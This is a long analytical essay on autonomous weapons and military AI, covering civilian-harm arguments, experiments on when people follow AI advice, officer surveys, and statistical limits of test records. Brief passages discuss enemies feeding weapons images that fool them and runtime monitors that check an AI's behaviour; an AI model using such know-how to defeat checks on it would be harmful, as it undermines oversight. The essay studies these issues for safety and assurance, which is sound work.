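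Ramos thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. But he opposes letting a machine decide whom to kill in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road could be playing, injured or planting a bomb, and he argues that telling these apart takes judgment about intentions and context that more data won't supply.

His own case gives only partial support to each half of this view. Every report he had supported the same conclusion, so software relying on those reports would probably have reached it too. It would have needed independent data, such as the positions of his own troops, to catch the mistake. One experienced officer's error under extreme strain also doesn't show that human judgment is better than a machine's. Arkin uses this kind of evidence to argue the opposite.

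Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in other places with little clutter, and Heller expects them to succeed first in the air and at sea. Yet the worst mistakes involving Patriot and the Vincennes happened in the air. The air stops being a simple setting when there are thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile.

### Safer strikes, but more of them

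More frequent strikes can cancel out a reduction in civilian deaths per strike, as in the earlier invented example. If a tool cuts civilian deaths per strike by a share *s*, the gain disappears when the number of strikes is multiplied by 1/(1 − *s*). For a cut of a fifth, that takes only 25 percent more strikes.

Armies usually want AI for speed. Schwarz and Renic cite a system with which officers could approve 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. Renic and Schwarz also point to the American drone programme, which began with the aim of killing senior terrorists and, in the view of the journalist Ryan Devereaux, ended up killing a stream of nobodies. President Obama later said that its machinery "started becoming too easy". Human pilots flew those drones, so precision made killing more tempting even without autonomy.

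More strikes do not always mean more deaths overall. An additional drone strike might replace an artillery barrage that would have killed more people, or help end a battle sooner. Anyone claiming that a weapon saves civilians needs three figures: the civilian deaths per strike, the number of strikes, and an estimate of what the army would have done without the weapon. CNA monitored both the number of civilian casualties in Afghanistan and the share of strikes that caused them, but the third figure is much harder to obtain.

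### Objections that do not depend on accuracy

Many critics would object to autonomous weapons even if they were accurate. The ICRC's 2018 report sets out the main reasons. One is dignity, because how someone dies matters as well as whether they die, and a machine that matches a person to a pattern can't recognise the value of the life it is ending. Another is responsibility. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon may know that it will attack a certain type of armoured vehicle within a certain area, but not which vehicle, or exactly where or when. This weakens the link between their intention and each death, compared with picking the target themselves.

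An army can still hold the commander who launched the weapon responsible, and the ICRC accepts that this settles part of the legal problem. It compares the moral problem to that of landmines, whose users don't know who will step on them. So the worry is not unique to AI, and governments can act on it, as many did when they agreed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997.

Philosophers have disagreed about whether autonomous weapons differ enough from other weapons to justify a special objection. Robert Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* concludes that the theoretical case for calling them evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but strong enough to support a ban. In a 2016 reply with the same title, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves argued that the supposed difference from accepted weapons is illusory, since killing someone with an artillery shell, for instance, shows that person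 no more respect.

Purves and Jenkins developed their own objection with Bradley Strawser. They imagine a sociopath who joins an army in a just war and obeys every rule, but only because he likes following orders. If it would be wrong to send him to kill people, they argue, it is wrong to send a machine, which can't act for moral reasons either. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, answers that this would also rule out self-driving cars, which most people welcome even though they sometimes have to make life-and-death choices. The comparison is limited because a car kills when something goes wrong, whereas a weapon often kills when it works as intended. Dombrovszki also expects autonomous weapons to operate only in militarised zones, where they would be unlikely to endanger civilians. The drone that hit an apartment building in Zaporizhzhia shows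 that this assumption is unsafe.

Renic and Schwarz challenge Arkin's explanation of atrocities. Rage causes some of them, but others are cold and orderly. In Vietnam, American commanders measured success by counting enemy bodies, which rewarded soldiers for killing anyone who could be called an enemy. Drawing on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, Renic and Schwarz argue that people lose their moral restraint when an authority approves the killing, when it becomes routine, and when they stop seeing the victims as human. A weapon that sorts people into categories and attacks them encourages all three. They stress that they are not equating such weapons with genocide.

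People designed the body count and carried it out, so Vietnam can be read as an argument against bad policy, whether people or machines do the shooting. But when people do it, the policy needs many of them to cooperate, and some may refuse. A machine carries out lawful and unlawful orders equally well unless its designers have built in a restriction that its owners can't remove. Arkin hopes for such restrictions, but a government that wanted to kill civilians would have no reason to install them.

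Heller asks the critics whether they would still forbid a machine that killed fewer civilians. If they would, they need to say how many additional deaths they would accept to keep the decision in human hands, and if they wouldn't, their objection is about accuracy. They can avoid the choice for now because nobody has shown that such a weapon exists.

The Red Cross's own proposal avoids much of this dispute by distinguishing between targets. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for UN talks in August, asks governments to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. These remain military objects, whereas a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be full of civilians by the afternoon. The proposal would allow automatic missile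 defence but rule out both the Ukrainian test near the front and the Russian drone programmed to find propane tanks.

### Whom the weapon is used against

Another criticism is that armed forces use talk of trust and ethics to make AI easier to adopt. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) makes this argument based on British, American and Australian military documents. These documents focus much more on how to make soldiers, the public and allies trust the technology than on whom the armed forces will use it against and why.

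The criticism also applies to calibrated trust, which would not have protected the families of the militants Lavender listed. But the study analyses documents, so it cannot show how far their wording changed what any army did. Trust also still matters once the purpose of a war is settled. The crew of the Gettysburg had a legitimate task, defending a carrier, and still fired at friendly jets.

### What anyone has measured

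The clearest measured reduction in civilian harm in this debate followed changes to the rules for air strikes and checkpoints, not the introduction of AI. International forces in Afghanistan made these changes after CNA analysed incidents there in 2009. Lewis and Ilachinski report that civilian harm fell by 20 percent within a year and continued to fall. Other changes in the war may have contributed, and CNA was assessing measures it had helped to design. But the share of operations that harmed civilians also fell where it could be measured, so a drop in the number of operations is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

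The same work documents a case in which caution led to deaths. Forces in Afghanistan stopped firing warning shots because a few had hurt civilians. Without these shots, soldiers had fewer ways to warn a driver who was approaching too fast, and civilian harm rose overall. However, the soldiers had given up a simple warning, not an intelligent weapon.

Automation has also saved lives. Auto GCAS has done so by steering jets away from the ground, but it is not a weapon. Patriot's success against ballistic missiles in 2003 is more relevant, because it involved an automated weapon and missiles too fast for people to handle unaided. That success supports using automation against incoming missiles, but it provides little evidence about machines that choose which people to kill.

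For that kind of weapon, supporters of the argument can't yet cite any documented reduction in civilian deaths. They offer evidence of human failings and forecasts of what machines will do. The opposite claim is also unproven. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) observes that the most technologically sophisticated wars have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation" instead of better outcomes for civilians. That is a fair answer to anyone who says the benefits have already arrived, but it doesn't show that the technology caused the devastation or that the same armies would have killed fewer people without it.

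The warning tools are more plausibly a missed opportunity, because they address known causes of death and a mistaken warning usually causes only a delay. Nobody has published a figure for the lives they would save. Lewis and Ilachinski wrote in 2022 that they saw no military seeking new equipment to protect civilians. Even precision-guided bombs, which armies often present as humane, were bought to hit targets more effectively, and they don't protect civilians whom the army has mistaken for the target.

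## Experiments on when people follow a machine's advice

Warnings about civilians near a target help only if the crew accepts the correct ones and can reject the incorrect ones. Accidents are poor evidence of how often people do this, because investigators mostly study cases that ended badly. In an experiment, researchers can decide beforehand which advice will be wrong and count how many people follow it.

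### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, sorted pictures of aircraft into friendly and enemy by the shape of the wings and tail. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 civilians aged 25 or under, all with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022. Each person practised on five pictures with feedback, then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten more. After most answers, the person saw a recommendation attributed to an AI program or a human analyst and could change the answer. The researchers had scripted the recommendations, and about half were wrong.

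On the easier pictures, where people could check the advice by looking carefully, cadets followed wrong AI advice in an estimated 8.3 percent of cases and civilians in 18.2 percent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser with "extensive testing and training" as for one still being tested, while civilians changed theirs almost equally often for both.

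Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but they acknowledge their study can't prove it. The cadets had chosen a military career, and they were already better at the task. On the five practice pictures, they identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly. The civilians managed 52 percent, about what guessing would produce, and someone who is guessing has little reason to reject bad advice. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap, but five pictures measure skill only roughly. The civilians also came from nine countries and took part before most people had used a chatbot.

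The study is much weaker evidence about under-reliance. It reports that cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice at about the same rate, 44 and 45 percent, but these are shares of all the easy trials with AI advice, and only about half of those trials had correct advice. The cadets' 229 "rejections" would therefore be almost nine in ten of roughly 258 correct recommendations. Cadets could identify most aircraft without help, so many had probably already given the same answer as the adviser and had nothing to change.

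When a question has two possible answers, advice that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, so someone who ignored all of it would not be relying on it too little. To test for under-reliance, researchers need advice that is better than the person's own judgment.

### How knowledge of AI changes reliance

The civilians came from a larger survey experiment. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave the aircraft task to about 9,000 adults in those nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. They scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, combining factual knowledge, familiarity and practical experience. People with no background changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent for people with a moderate background, then fell to 16 percent for those at the top of the scale.

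Horowitz and Kahn explain this curve by the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People who know nothing about AI may be wary of it. Those who know a little have learned what it can do but not where it fails, so they are more willing to follow it. Those who know more have also learned when to check it.

The fall at the top of the scale is less certain than the rise. The 16 percent appears to come from applying the researchers' equation to a score of 1, but nobody scored above 0.9. At 0.9, the equation gives about 19 percent, almost the same as for people with no background. Very few of the 9,000 people knew much about AI, and only 25 answered both factual questions correctly.

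Half the advice was right, so changing an answer was also not an error in itself. The results for people who had done badly during practice are better evidence about calibration. In that group, about half the changes made by people with little background in AI were improvements, as expected by chance, compared with nearly 70 percent of those made by people with the most background. Knowledge of AI seems to have helped them choose which advice to follow, which matters more than how often they followed it.

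People who trusted AI in general more than average followed a well-tested program more often than one still in testing. The testing made less difference to those who trusted AI less than average. If soldiers behave similarly, good test results may do little to reassure those who most distrust a system.

### Random advice about whom to kill

Bad advice has a larger effect when people can't check it. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested this first on 135 students and then on 423 adults online. Participants saw eight aerial pictures in about five seconds, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which one it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

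To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They also explained that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so never firing was not a safe choice.

When the robot disagreed, the students changed 58.3 percent of their answers and the online participants changed 67.3 percent. When it agreed, both groups changed less than 3 percent. The students' first answers were right 72.1 percent of the time, but their final answers after a disagreement were right only 53.8 percent of the time.

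These averages show roughly how often the students gave up a correct answer. If their first answers were as accurate on these trials as on the others, then in 100 disagreements they started with about 72 correct answers, changed 58 answers and ended with 54 correct. They must have changed about 38 correct answers to wrong ones, or 53 percent of their correct answers, and corrected about 20 mistakes, or 72 percent of their wrong ones.

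The same calculation suggests that the online participants gave up about 70 percent of their correct answers. This figure is less reliable because it implies that they gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones, and Holbrook and colleagues found the opposite with their statistical model.

By the definition used here, the participants over-trusted the robot, since random advice deserves no trust. But they had little chance to find out that the advice was random. The robot told them it could process such images, though it might make mistakes, and nobody told them which answers were right. Suppose a participant who is right 72 percent of the time believes the robot is right 80 percent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, the participant should expect the robot to be right in about 61 percent of their disagreements, and should therefore switch to its answer.

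The random robot disagreed with participants on six of the 12 pictures, which Holbrook and colleagues suggest might have made them suspicious. But a participant and a robot with the accuracies in that example would disagree on four or five (about 37 percent), and few people would notice the difference. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people assume an unfamiliar machine is competent, but weaker evidence that they would keep believing it after seeing it fail.

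Students relied on the robot more when they were less sure of themselves. Those who changed their answers had rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept them. This is sensible if people's confidence matches their accuracy, but it fails with someone like the coordinator on the Vincennes, who was sure that a climbing airliner was an attacking fighter.

These rates are closer to those in the aircraft experiments than they look. Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers after 23 percent of all recommendations, but only about half the recommendations contradicted their initial answers. If participants rarely changed an answer when the adviser agreed with it, they changed their answers after about 46 percent of disagreements. The equivalent figure for the West Point cadets is about 28 percent.

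### Whether it matters that the adviser is a machine

Some of what looks like over-reliance on AI may be a willingness to take advice from anyone. The West Point cadets changed their answers about equally often for the AI and the human analyst. Horowitz and Kahn's participants followed a human slightly more often than an AI when both were well tested, but followed the AI more often when both were still in testing. Holbrook and colleagues had no human adviser for comparison, but they varied the robot's appearance and found that it made little difference. Online participants changed their answers 67.9 percent of the time when a talking humanoid disagreed with them, and 65.1 percent of the time when a plain machine disagreed in a text box.

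All these participants had only just met their adviser. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had worked with an adviser for three months in a simulated command centre. The adviser was a robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. At the end, each cadet faced an imaginary war and chose among five ways of dividing the deaths between soldiers and civilians. Saving all the civilians would result in 6 million deaths in total, while saving all the soldiers would result in 4 million.

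The adviser first recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their choice: 49 percent of those advised by a robot and 48 percent of those advised by a person. The adviser then recommended protecting the civilians instead, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Sixteen of the 30 ended with their original choice.

With such small groups, the study could have missed a difference of about 25 percentage points between the robot and the person. It also had no group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers only because someone asked them again. Since the dilemma has no agreed answer, changing an answer does not show over-reliance. The second reversal does suggest that the cadets had not simply adopted the adviser's values. Tossell and colleagues recommend presenting competing considerations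 together, because the most recent advice might otherwise have too much influence.

In both cadet studies, researchers decided in advance what the adviser would recommend. A current AI model can answer questions and defend its recommendation, which might make bad advice more persuasive or help the user find the mistake. These experiments don't test which effect is stronger.

### Help that reduced misuse but increased disuse

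An AI system can display how confident it is in each answer, but this helps users decide when to rely on it only if the displayed confidence is accurate. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs with an AI's help. The AI's accuracy was 70 percent throughout, but the researchers varied the confidence it displayed.

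| AI's average stated confidence | Rate at which people adopted its advice | Gain in accuracy from using the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent (too low) | 40 percent | 6.5 points |
| 70 percent (accurate) | 57 percent | 11.9 points |
| 80 percent (too high) | 70 percent | 7.2 points |

When the AI overstated its confidence, misuse (adopting wrong advice) rose from 28 to 41 percent on the study's measure. When it understated its confidence, disuse (rejecting correct advice) rose from 73 to 83 percent. Only about a quarter of the people whose AI misstated its confidence noticed. The earlier experiments used random advice, but this AI's advice was good enough that people lost accuracy by rejecting it, so the study could show real under-reliance.

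In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident. During practice, participants also saw which answers were right and how well the AI had done overall. About three-quarters of those whose AI was overconfident or underconfident now recognised this. Those with an overconfident AI followed wrong advice less often, but they also rejected correct advice more often, so their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

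These participants were right to trust the AI's confidence scores less, but they drew too broad a conclusion and lost trust in its answers as well. If an AI claims 80 percent confidence but is right 70 percent of the time, users should subtract ten points from its stated confidence and still follow it whenever its chance of being right is better than their own.

The task, which used city photographs, was far from military work, and the participants were not soldiers. Li and colleagues also ran the two experiments one after the other and did not randomly assign people to receive help, so differences between the groups may explain part of the result. Even so, the study shows why a drop in misuse is not enough to prove that training or a new display works, since misuse would also disappear if the change made people reject all advice.

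### How one habit can produce both errors

An invented example shows how the same operator can rely on a system too much and too little. The operator identifies 90 percent of vehicles correctly by day but only 60 percent in haze. A program is right 75 percent of the time in both conditions, and its mistakes are unrelated to the operator's. When they disagree, the operator accepts the program's answer half the time, which is too often by day and not often enough in haze.

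| Condition | Operator alone | Accepts half of disagreements | Always accepts the program's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 90 percent correct | 82.5 percent | 75 percent |
| Haze | 60 percent correct | 67.5 percent | 75 percent |

The operator should ignore the program by day and always follow it in haze. The operator loses 7.5 points by following it too often by day, and the same amount by not following it often enough in haze. Telling the operator to trust the program more would improve the results in haze but worsen them by day.

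Operators could do better if they noticed how their own accuracy changed with the conditions. The students who deferred to the robot when unsure were trying to do something like this. But they also needed to know how good the robot was, and they had no reliable way to find out during the experiment.

### Whether distrust spreads from one drone to others

A pilot who sees one drone fail might stop trusting the others that work properly. Psychologists call this the pull-down effect, and it had appeared in earlier laboratory studies. Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory tested for it in 13 experienced fighter pilots, using a realistic cockpit simulator. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes the results.

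Each pilot flew six missions with four drones, watched them for errors and chose one to attack a target on the ground. In four of the missions, one drone was unreliable, but the pilots' trust in the other three did not fall significantly. Watching the unreliable drone took more mental effort, and pilots reported a lower workload when they trusted a drone more. The researchers gave some drones different names and suggested that they had different abilities, to help pilots tell them apart, but this made no clear difference.

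These pilots seem to have had what Lee and See call specificity, since they lowered their trust only in the machine that failed. But with 13 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate pull-down effect, and Lyons told Dolan that other researchers needed to repeat it. Also, the pilots' job in the simulator was to look for errors, and they could compare four drones side by side. A crew with a single console can't make that comparison and may not see the error.

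Despite this result, pilots sometimes have good reason to trust the other machines less after one makes a mistake. If four drones run the same software and one mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, the other three may well do the same. Pilots should trust all four less if the fault is in the shared software, but only the one that made the mistake if the fault is a damaged sensor.

### What officers say they trust

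Surveys of officers show what would make them more willing to trust AI, but not what they would do with it. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed officers there and at the Naval War College (Lushenko 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). Each officer read nine versions of an imagined war in which the US Army used a new AI technology. The versions randomly varied nine features, including the technology's precision, its autonomy, who regulated it and the number of civilians killed, so Lushenko could estimate each feature's separate effect on trust.

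On a scale from 0 to 1, the officers' trust was 0.31 lower with the most civilian deaths than with the fewest, by far the largest effect. Trust was 0.11 higher with maximum precision than with moderate precision. It was 0.09 lower with full autonomy than with control shared between human and machine, and 0.09 higher with international regulation than with none. Whether American adversaries were also using the technology made no clear difference.

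These answers seem to mix trust with approval. Lushenko defines trust as deciding to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. But a weapon can work as intended and still kill many civilians, and an international agreement doesn't by itself make software more accurate. The officers may partly have been objecting to some uses of AI. Wood makes a similar distinction between a weapon's performance and its morality.

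The officers in the survey judged a technology that armies use in battle, so their answers are probably better evidence about weapons than about software that advises a president on strategy. Lushenko nevertheless presents the survey as evidence about advice to senior leaders.

Stated trust also predicts behaviour poorly. Lushenko (2023) warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers can approve weapons they do not trust. In the West Point study, cadets scored slightly higher than civilians on general trust in AI (0.61 against 0.59) but followed its wrong advice less than half as often. A commander who screened crews with a questionnaire about AI could easily choose the wrong people.

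### How far volunteers can stand in for crews in combat

The participants in these studies risked almost nothing. The West Point cadets earned a bonus of 0.1 percent of their course points, and Holbrook's online participants earned $4.50. Lushenko acknowledges that a survey can't reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep in a crisis. The Auto GCAS research sampled about 500 F-16 pilots between 2015 and 2018, according to the National Academies. It comes closer to real conditions because those pilots depended on the system for their lives, but it mostly measured attitudes.

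The advice in these experiments was also wrong far more often than it is in many real systems, because rare mistakes would give researchers too little to study. An adviser that was wrong once in 1,000 recommendations would make only about two mistakes in an experiment the size of the West Point one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found that people make more errors of automation bias when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A crew that has seen a system work for months may therefore be more likely to follow its rare wrong advice than a volunteer who has used it for ten minutes.

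Other differences could make crews safer, since they have training and may be able to ask a colleague or consult another sensor. But an army can train crews to accept the machine's answer, as the US Army did with Patriot before 2003. Kahn and colleagues note that standing procedures can produce excessive reliance even if the individual operator isn't prone to it. An experiment on one person at a computer leaves out orders and the chain of command.

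It also usually leaves out cases in which the machine gives no advice. In the aircraft task, participants could reconsider an answer only after receiving a recommendation. The experiment therefore could not measure how often people fail to act because a system raises no alarm, which was the crew's situation at Dhahran.

Danger could make people trust a machine too little or too much. A reply in War on the Rocks quotes researchers who reported that soldiers were wary of using remotely piloted aircraft "in situations in which their lives are at risk". But the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed they were in danger and accepted the computer's label.

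What the machine advises may matter more than how afraid people are. Holbrook's participants were less willing to change their answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. They were safe at a desk and had just seen pictures of children. A crew under attack could die if it wrongly accepts that an approaching object is friendly, so it may do the opposite and rely too much on the machine when it reports a threat and too little when it reports none.

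## What calibrated trust would require

A crew can match its trust to a system's dependability only if someone has measured that dependability and passed on the result in a form the crew can use. Tate (2021), who works at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation that advises the Pentagon, defines trustworthiness in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*. On this definition, a system is trustworthy to the extent that it dependably does its job when people use it correctly, dependably does nothing undesirable, and suits its users well enough that they dependably do use it correctly. A weapon can therefore pass every technical test and still be untrustworthy if its users can't be relied on to use it correctly. Tate gives the example of a self-driving car that needs its driver to take over suddenly after hours of boredom.

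Officials also have to know when a system is trustworthy. Tate calls a system assured once the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in it to permit its use in specified contexts. Engineers can justify that confidence in an assurance case, a written argument that ties each claim about the system to evidence. An assurance case for Patriot would have included the claim that the radar could track a missile, and should have included the assumption that a battery ran for only a few hours at a time. Anyone who knew how batteries operated in the Gulf could have seen that the assumption was false. But the document would have helped only if somebody had used it to work out how long a battery could run and still track missiles, which officials did not do even with the Israeli data.

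Tate also rejects the common promise to "build in" trust, because different people need different evidence. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. This may have reassured passengers, but it gave regulators no evidence about the aircraft.

### How much a clean test record proves

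Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a medical paper, gives this exact formula. For more than about 30 trials, this value of *p* is very close to 3/*n*, so medical researchers call this approximation the rule of three.

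By this rule, Auto GCAS's 1,670 recoveries without a failure give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 0.18 percent, or one failure in 557 recoveries. The true rate may be far lower. The bound means only that if the rate were any higher, such a long clean record would have had less than a 5 percent chance. As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, this differs from being 95 percent sure that the rate is below the bound. To be that sure, testers also need to state how likely they thought each failure rate was before the tests began.

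| Failure-free trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 2.5 million encounters at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 25,000 |
| 1,670 | 1 in 557 | about 4,500 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 250 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 25 |
| 7.5 million | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 |

The last column uses the rough number of chances that Patriot batteries had to misidentify a friendly aircraft in 2003. Scharre (2016) warns in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that policymakers might reasonably think a weapon safe if tests showed a one in 10,000 chance of friendly fire. Over the millions of encounters in a major campaign, that weapon could still attack friendly forces hundreds of times.

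To support a failure rate of one in 100,000, testers would need 300,000 trials without a failure, about 180 times as many as Auto GCAS had. Its final test programme ran from 2008 to 2010. At that pace, 300,000 trials would take more than three centuries. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 474,000 trials.

People can easily claim such a low rate without evidence. Scharre recalls that after the space shuttle Challenger was lost, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle as low as one in 100,000, while working engineers put it at about one in 100. By the rule of three, supporting the managers' figure would have required a successful launch every day for about 820 years. The shuttle Columbia was lost fewer than 100 missions after Challenger, which suggests the engineers were closer.

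Even the 0.18 percent bound for Auto GCAS may be too low, because the recoveries came from only 103 flights. Recoveries on the same flight shared an aircraft, a map and the day's weather, so they were not fully independent. If each flight counted as one trial, the bound would be 2.9 percent. The right figure probably lies between the two. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops methods for judging software when tests may be correlated.

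A clean record also depends on how hard the testers looked for failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which covers the rule of three in medicine, advises readers to ask how thorough the search was, how many patients took part and for how long. A targeting program's mistakes are easier to miss than a failed pull-up, because someone has to find out who was in the building.

The rule can also mislead in the opposite direction. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulators who apply it to a side effect nobody saw in trials may assign that effect too high a frequency. Similarly, an army that reads 3/*n* as the expected failure rate will place too little trust in any system with a short test record, however good the system is.

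### When the record stops applying

A bound from past trials applies to future use only if that use resembles the trials. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists weather, terrain, background traffic, friendly forces and enemy actions among the things that vary, and estimates that a system could meet billions to trillions of combinations. Only twenty factors with three settings each would give about 3.5 billion.

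Testers can choose the combinations that seem most important and simulate many others, but they can still miss one. Scharre describes how eight F-22 fighters suffered a total computer failure when they crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Test flights that stayed on one side of the line would not have revealed the fault, however many there were.

A large total can also hide how little testing took place in a rare condition. If 17 of 1,670 trials were in fog, the bound for fog alone would be about 16 percent.

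The enemy makes the problem worse by choosing the conditions in which a weapon operates. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), lists jamming, false signals and the use of civilians as shields among the possible causes of failure. If one image in 100,000 fools a weapon, the flaw looks negligible in random testing, but an enemy who discovers that image can display it every time.

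Software updates cause another problem, because the earlier trials tested a different program. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving vehicles, points out that changing a system's machine-learning core also changes the failures its safety systems must handle. If an army updates a weapon after every 1,000 trials and counts none of the earlier trials, the bound never falls below 0.3 percent. Yet the Department of Defense recommends rapid, repeated updates so that systems can keep up with the enemy.

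*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes ways to carry old evidence forward if the developers can justify assuming that a change made the system safer. That assumption is easier to justify for rule-based software, where an engineer can point to the lines that changed, than for a retrained model, whose internal numbers may all have changed.

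Full retesting can also kill people by delaying a repair. The Army corrected Patriot's clock error within five days of receiving the Israeli data. Requiring thousands of new trials would have left a known and deadly fault in place. A small correction to such a fault should need much less testing than a new way of recognising targets.

### How well people do the same task

An army then has to compare the machine's failure rate with people's in the same conditions, but no human failure rate exists for soldiers choosing targets. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* compares self-driving cars with the average driver, who fails once in 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a car would need to drive 300 million miles without a failure to show that it matches that rate.

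The Department of Defense recommends using human performance as a baseline for autonomous systems. It acknowledges that suitable standards may not exist, that experts may have to interpret some standards, and that its tools for this work are still in development.

The number of test cases needed to compare soldiers with a machine depends on how rare their mistakes are. Suppose soldiers attack the wrong target in 5 percent of simulated cases and a machine does so in 2 percent. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 590 cases for the soldiers and 590 for the machine to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. An army could run that many in a few weeks of exercises. If both error rates were a hundred times smaller, researchers would need about 61,000 cases for each, so a direct comparison may be impractical when errors are rare.

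Exercises may also make soldiers look more reliable than they are in combat, since soldiers who are rested and safe probably make fewer mistakes. An army that compares a machine with soldiers in an exercise may therefore reject a machine that would have saved lives.

The comparison should include people working with the machine, since that is how armies will use most systems. Tate cites AI systems that read medical images. They helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments, but in clinical practice they raised costs without improving detection, and some patients did worse. One explanation is that doctors behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. A military trial could mislead for the same reason, especially if an officer is watching.

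### Limits a crew can recognise

The Department of Defense wants testing to establish when a system works, when it doesn't, and when its performance is unknown. Testers describe these conditions in terms of sensors and data, but crews have to judge them from a cockpit or a control station, so someone has to translate the findings into instructions for them. In this table, the first two rows are invented and the last comes from Patriot.

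| What testers know | What to tell the crew |
|---|---|
| Errors rise when image contrast is low | Do not rely on the labels after sunset or in fog |
| The training examples included few buses | Check every "missile launcher" on a public road with another sensor |
| The range gate moves by 20 percent in eight hours | Restart the system at least every eight hours |

The Army's 1991 warning about "very long run times" lacked an instruction like the last one.

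Strict limits can also stop crews from finding good new uses for a weapon. Engineers designed the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb for fixed targets such as buildings, but crews later worked out techniques for hitting moving vehicles with it when they needed to. The Department of Defense gives this as an example of useful adaptation. Its guidebook also warns that when a mission changes, commanders may use an autonomous system where it does not work, or fail to use it where it would. Crews therefore need a quick way to request tests of a new use, because a permanent ban on everything untested would lead to disuse wherever the test programme has gaps.

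### Systems that report their own faults

The crew cannot see some conditions, so the system has to detect them. The Department of Defense includes a system's ability to report problems it cannot handle as part of trustworthiness. With a display showing when the IFF had last worked correctly, the watch on the Gettysburg could have known how little a missing reply meant.

Faulty equipment may not detect its own fault, so such a display would work better if it regularly queried a friendly transponder known to be working and marked the IFF as unreliable whenever no answer came back. These queries use a little radio time and may help an enemy locate the ship.

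Uncertainty is harder to detect than a broken part. Scharre describes a study in which image-recognition programs identified static and abstract wavy lines as animals or objects with more than 99.6 percent confidence. Newer programs may avoid those mistakes, but the study shows why a program's own confidence score is weak protection against unfamiliar inputs. Developers can add a separate, simpler monitor that checks the program's behaviour against fixed limits and switches to a safe fallback when the program breaks them. The Department of Defense calls this runtime assurance. A monitor can easily enforce a boundary on a map, but it can't enforce a rule against attacking civilians unless it can recognise them.

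More warnings do not always help. Scharre recounts the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where the control room had some 2,000 alarms. A repair tag hid the light showing that one valve was wrongly closed, and the light for another valve, which was stuck open, had failed. Operators took eight minutes to discover the first problem and two hours and 20 minutes for the second. A weapon's fault reports have to be few enough for its crew to take seriously, or the crew will silence them, as F-16 pilots and the Stark's operator did with their alarms.

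### Training with failures and time to check

A crew that trains on a reliable system may never see it fail. If the system fails once in 1,000 cases, a trainee who handles 200 cases has an 82 percent chance of seeing no failures. Instructors therefore have to add failures to the training.

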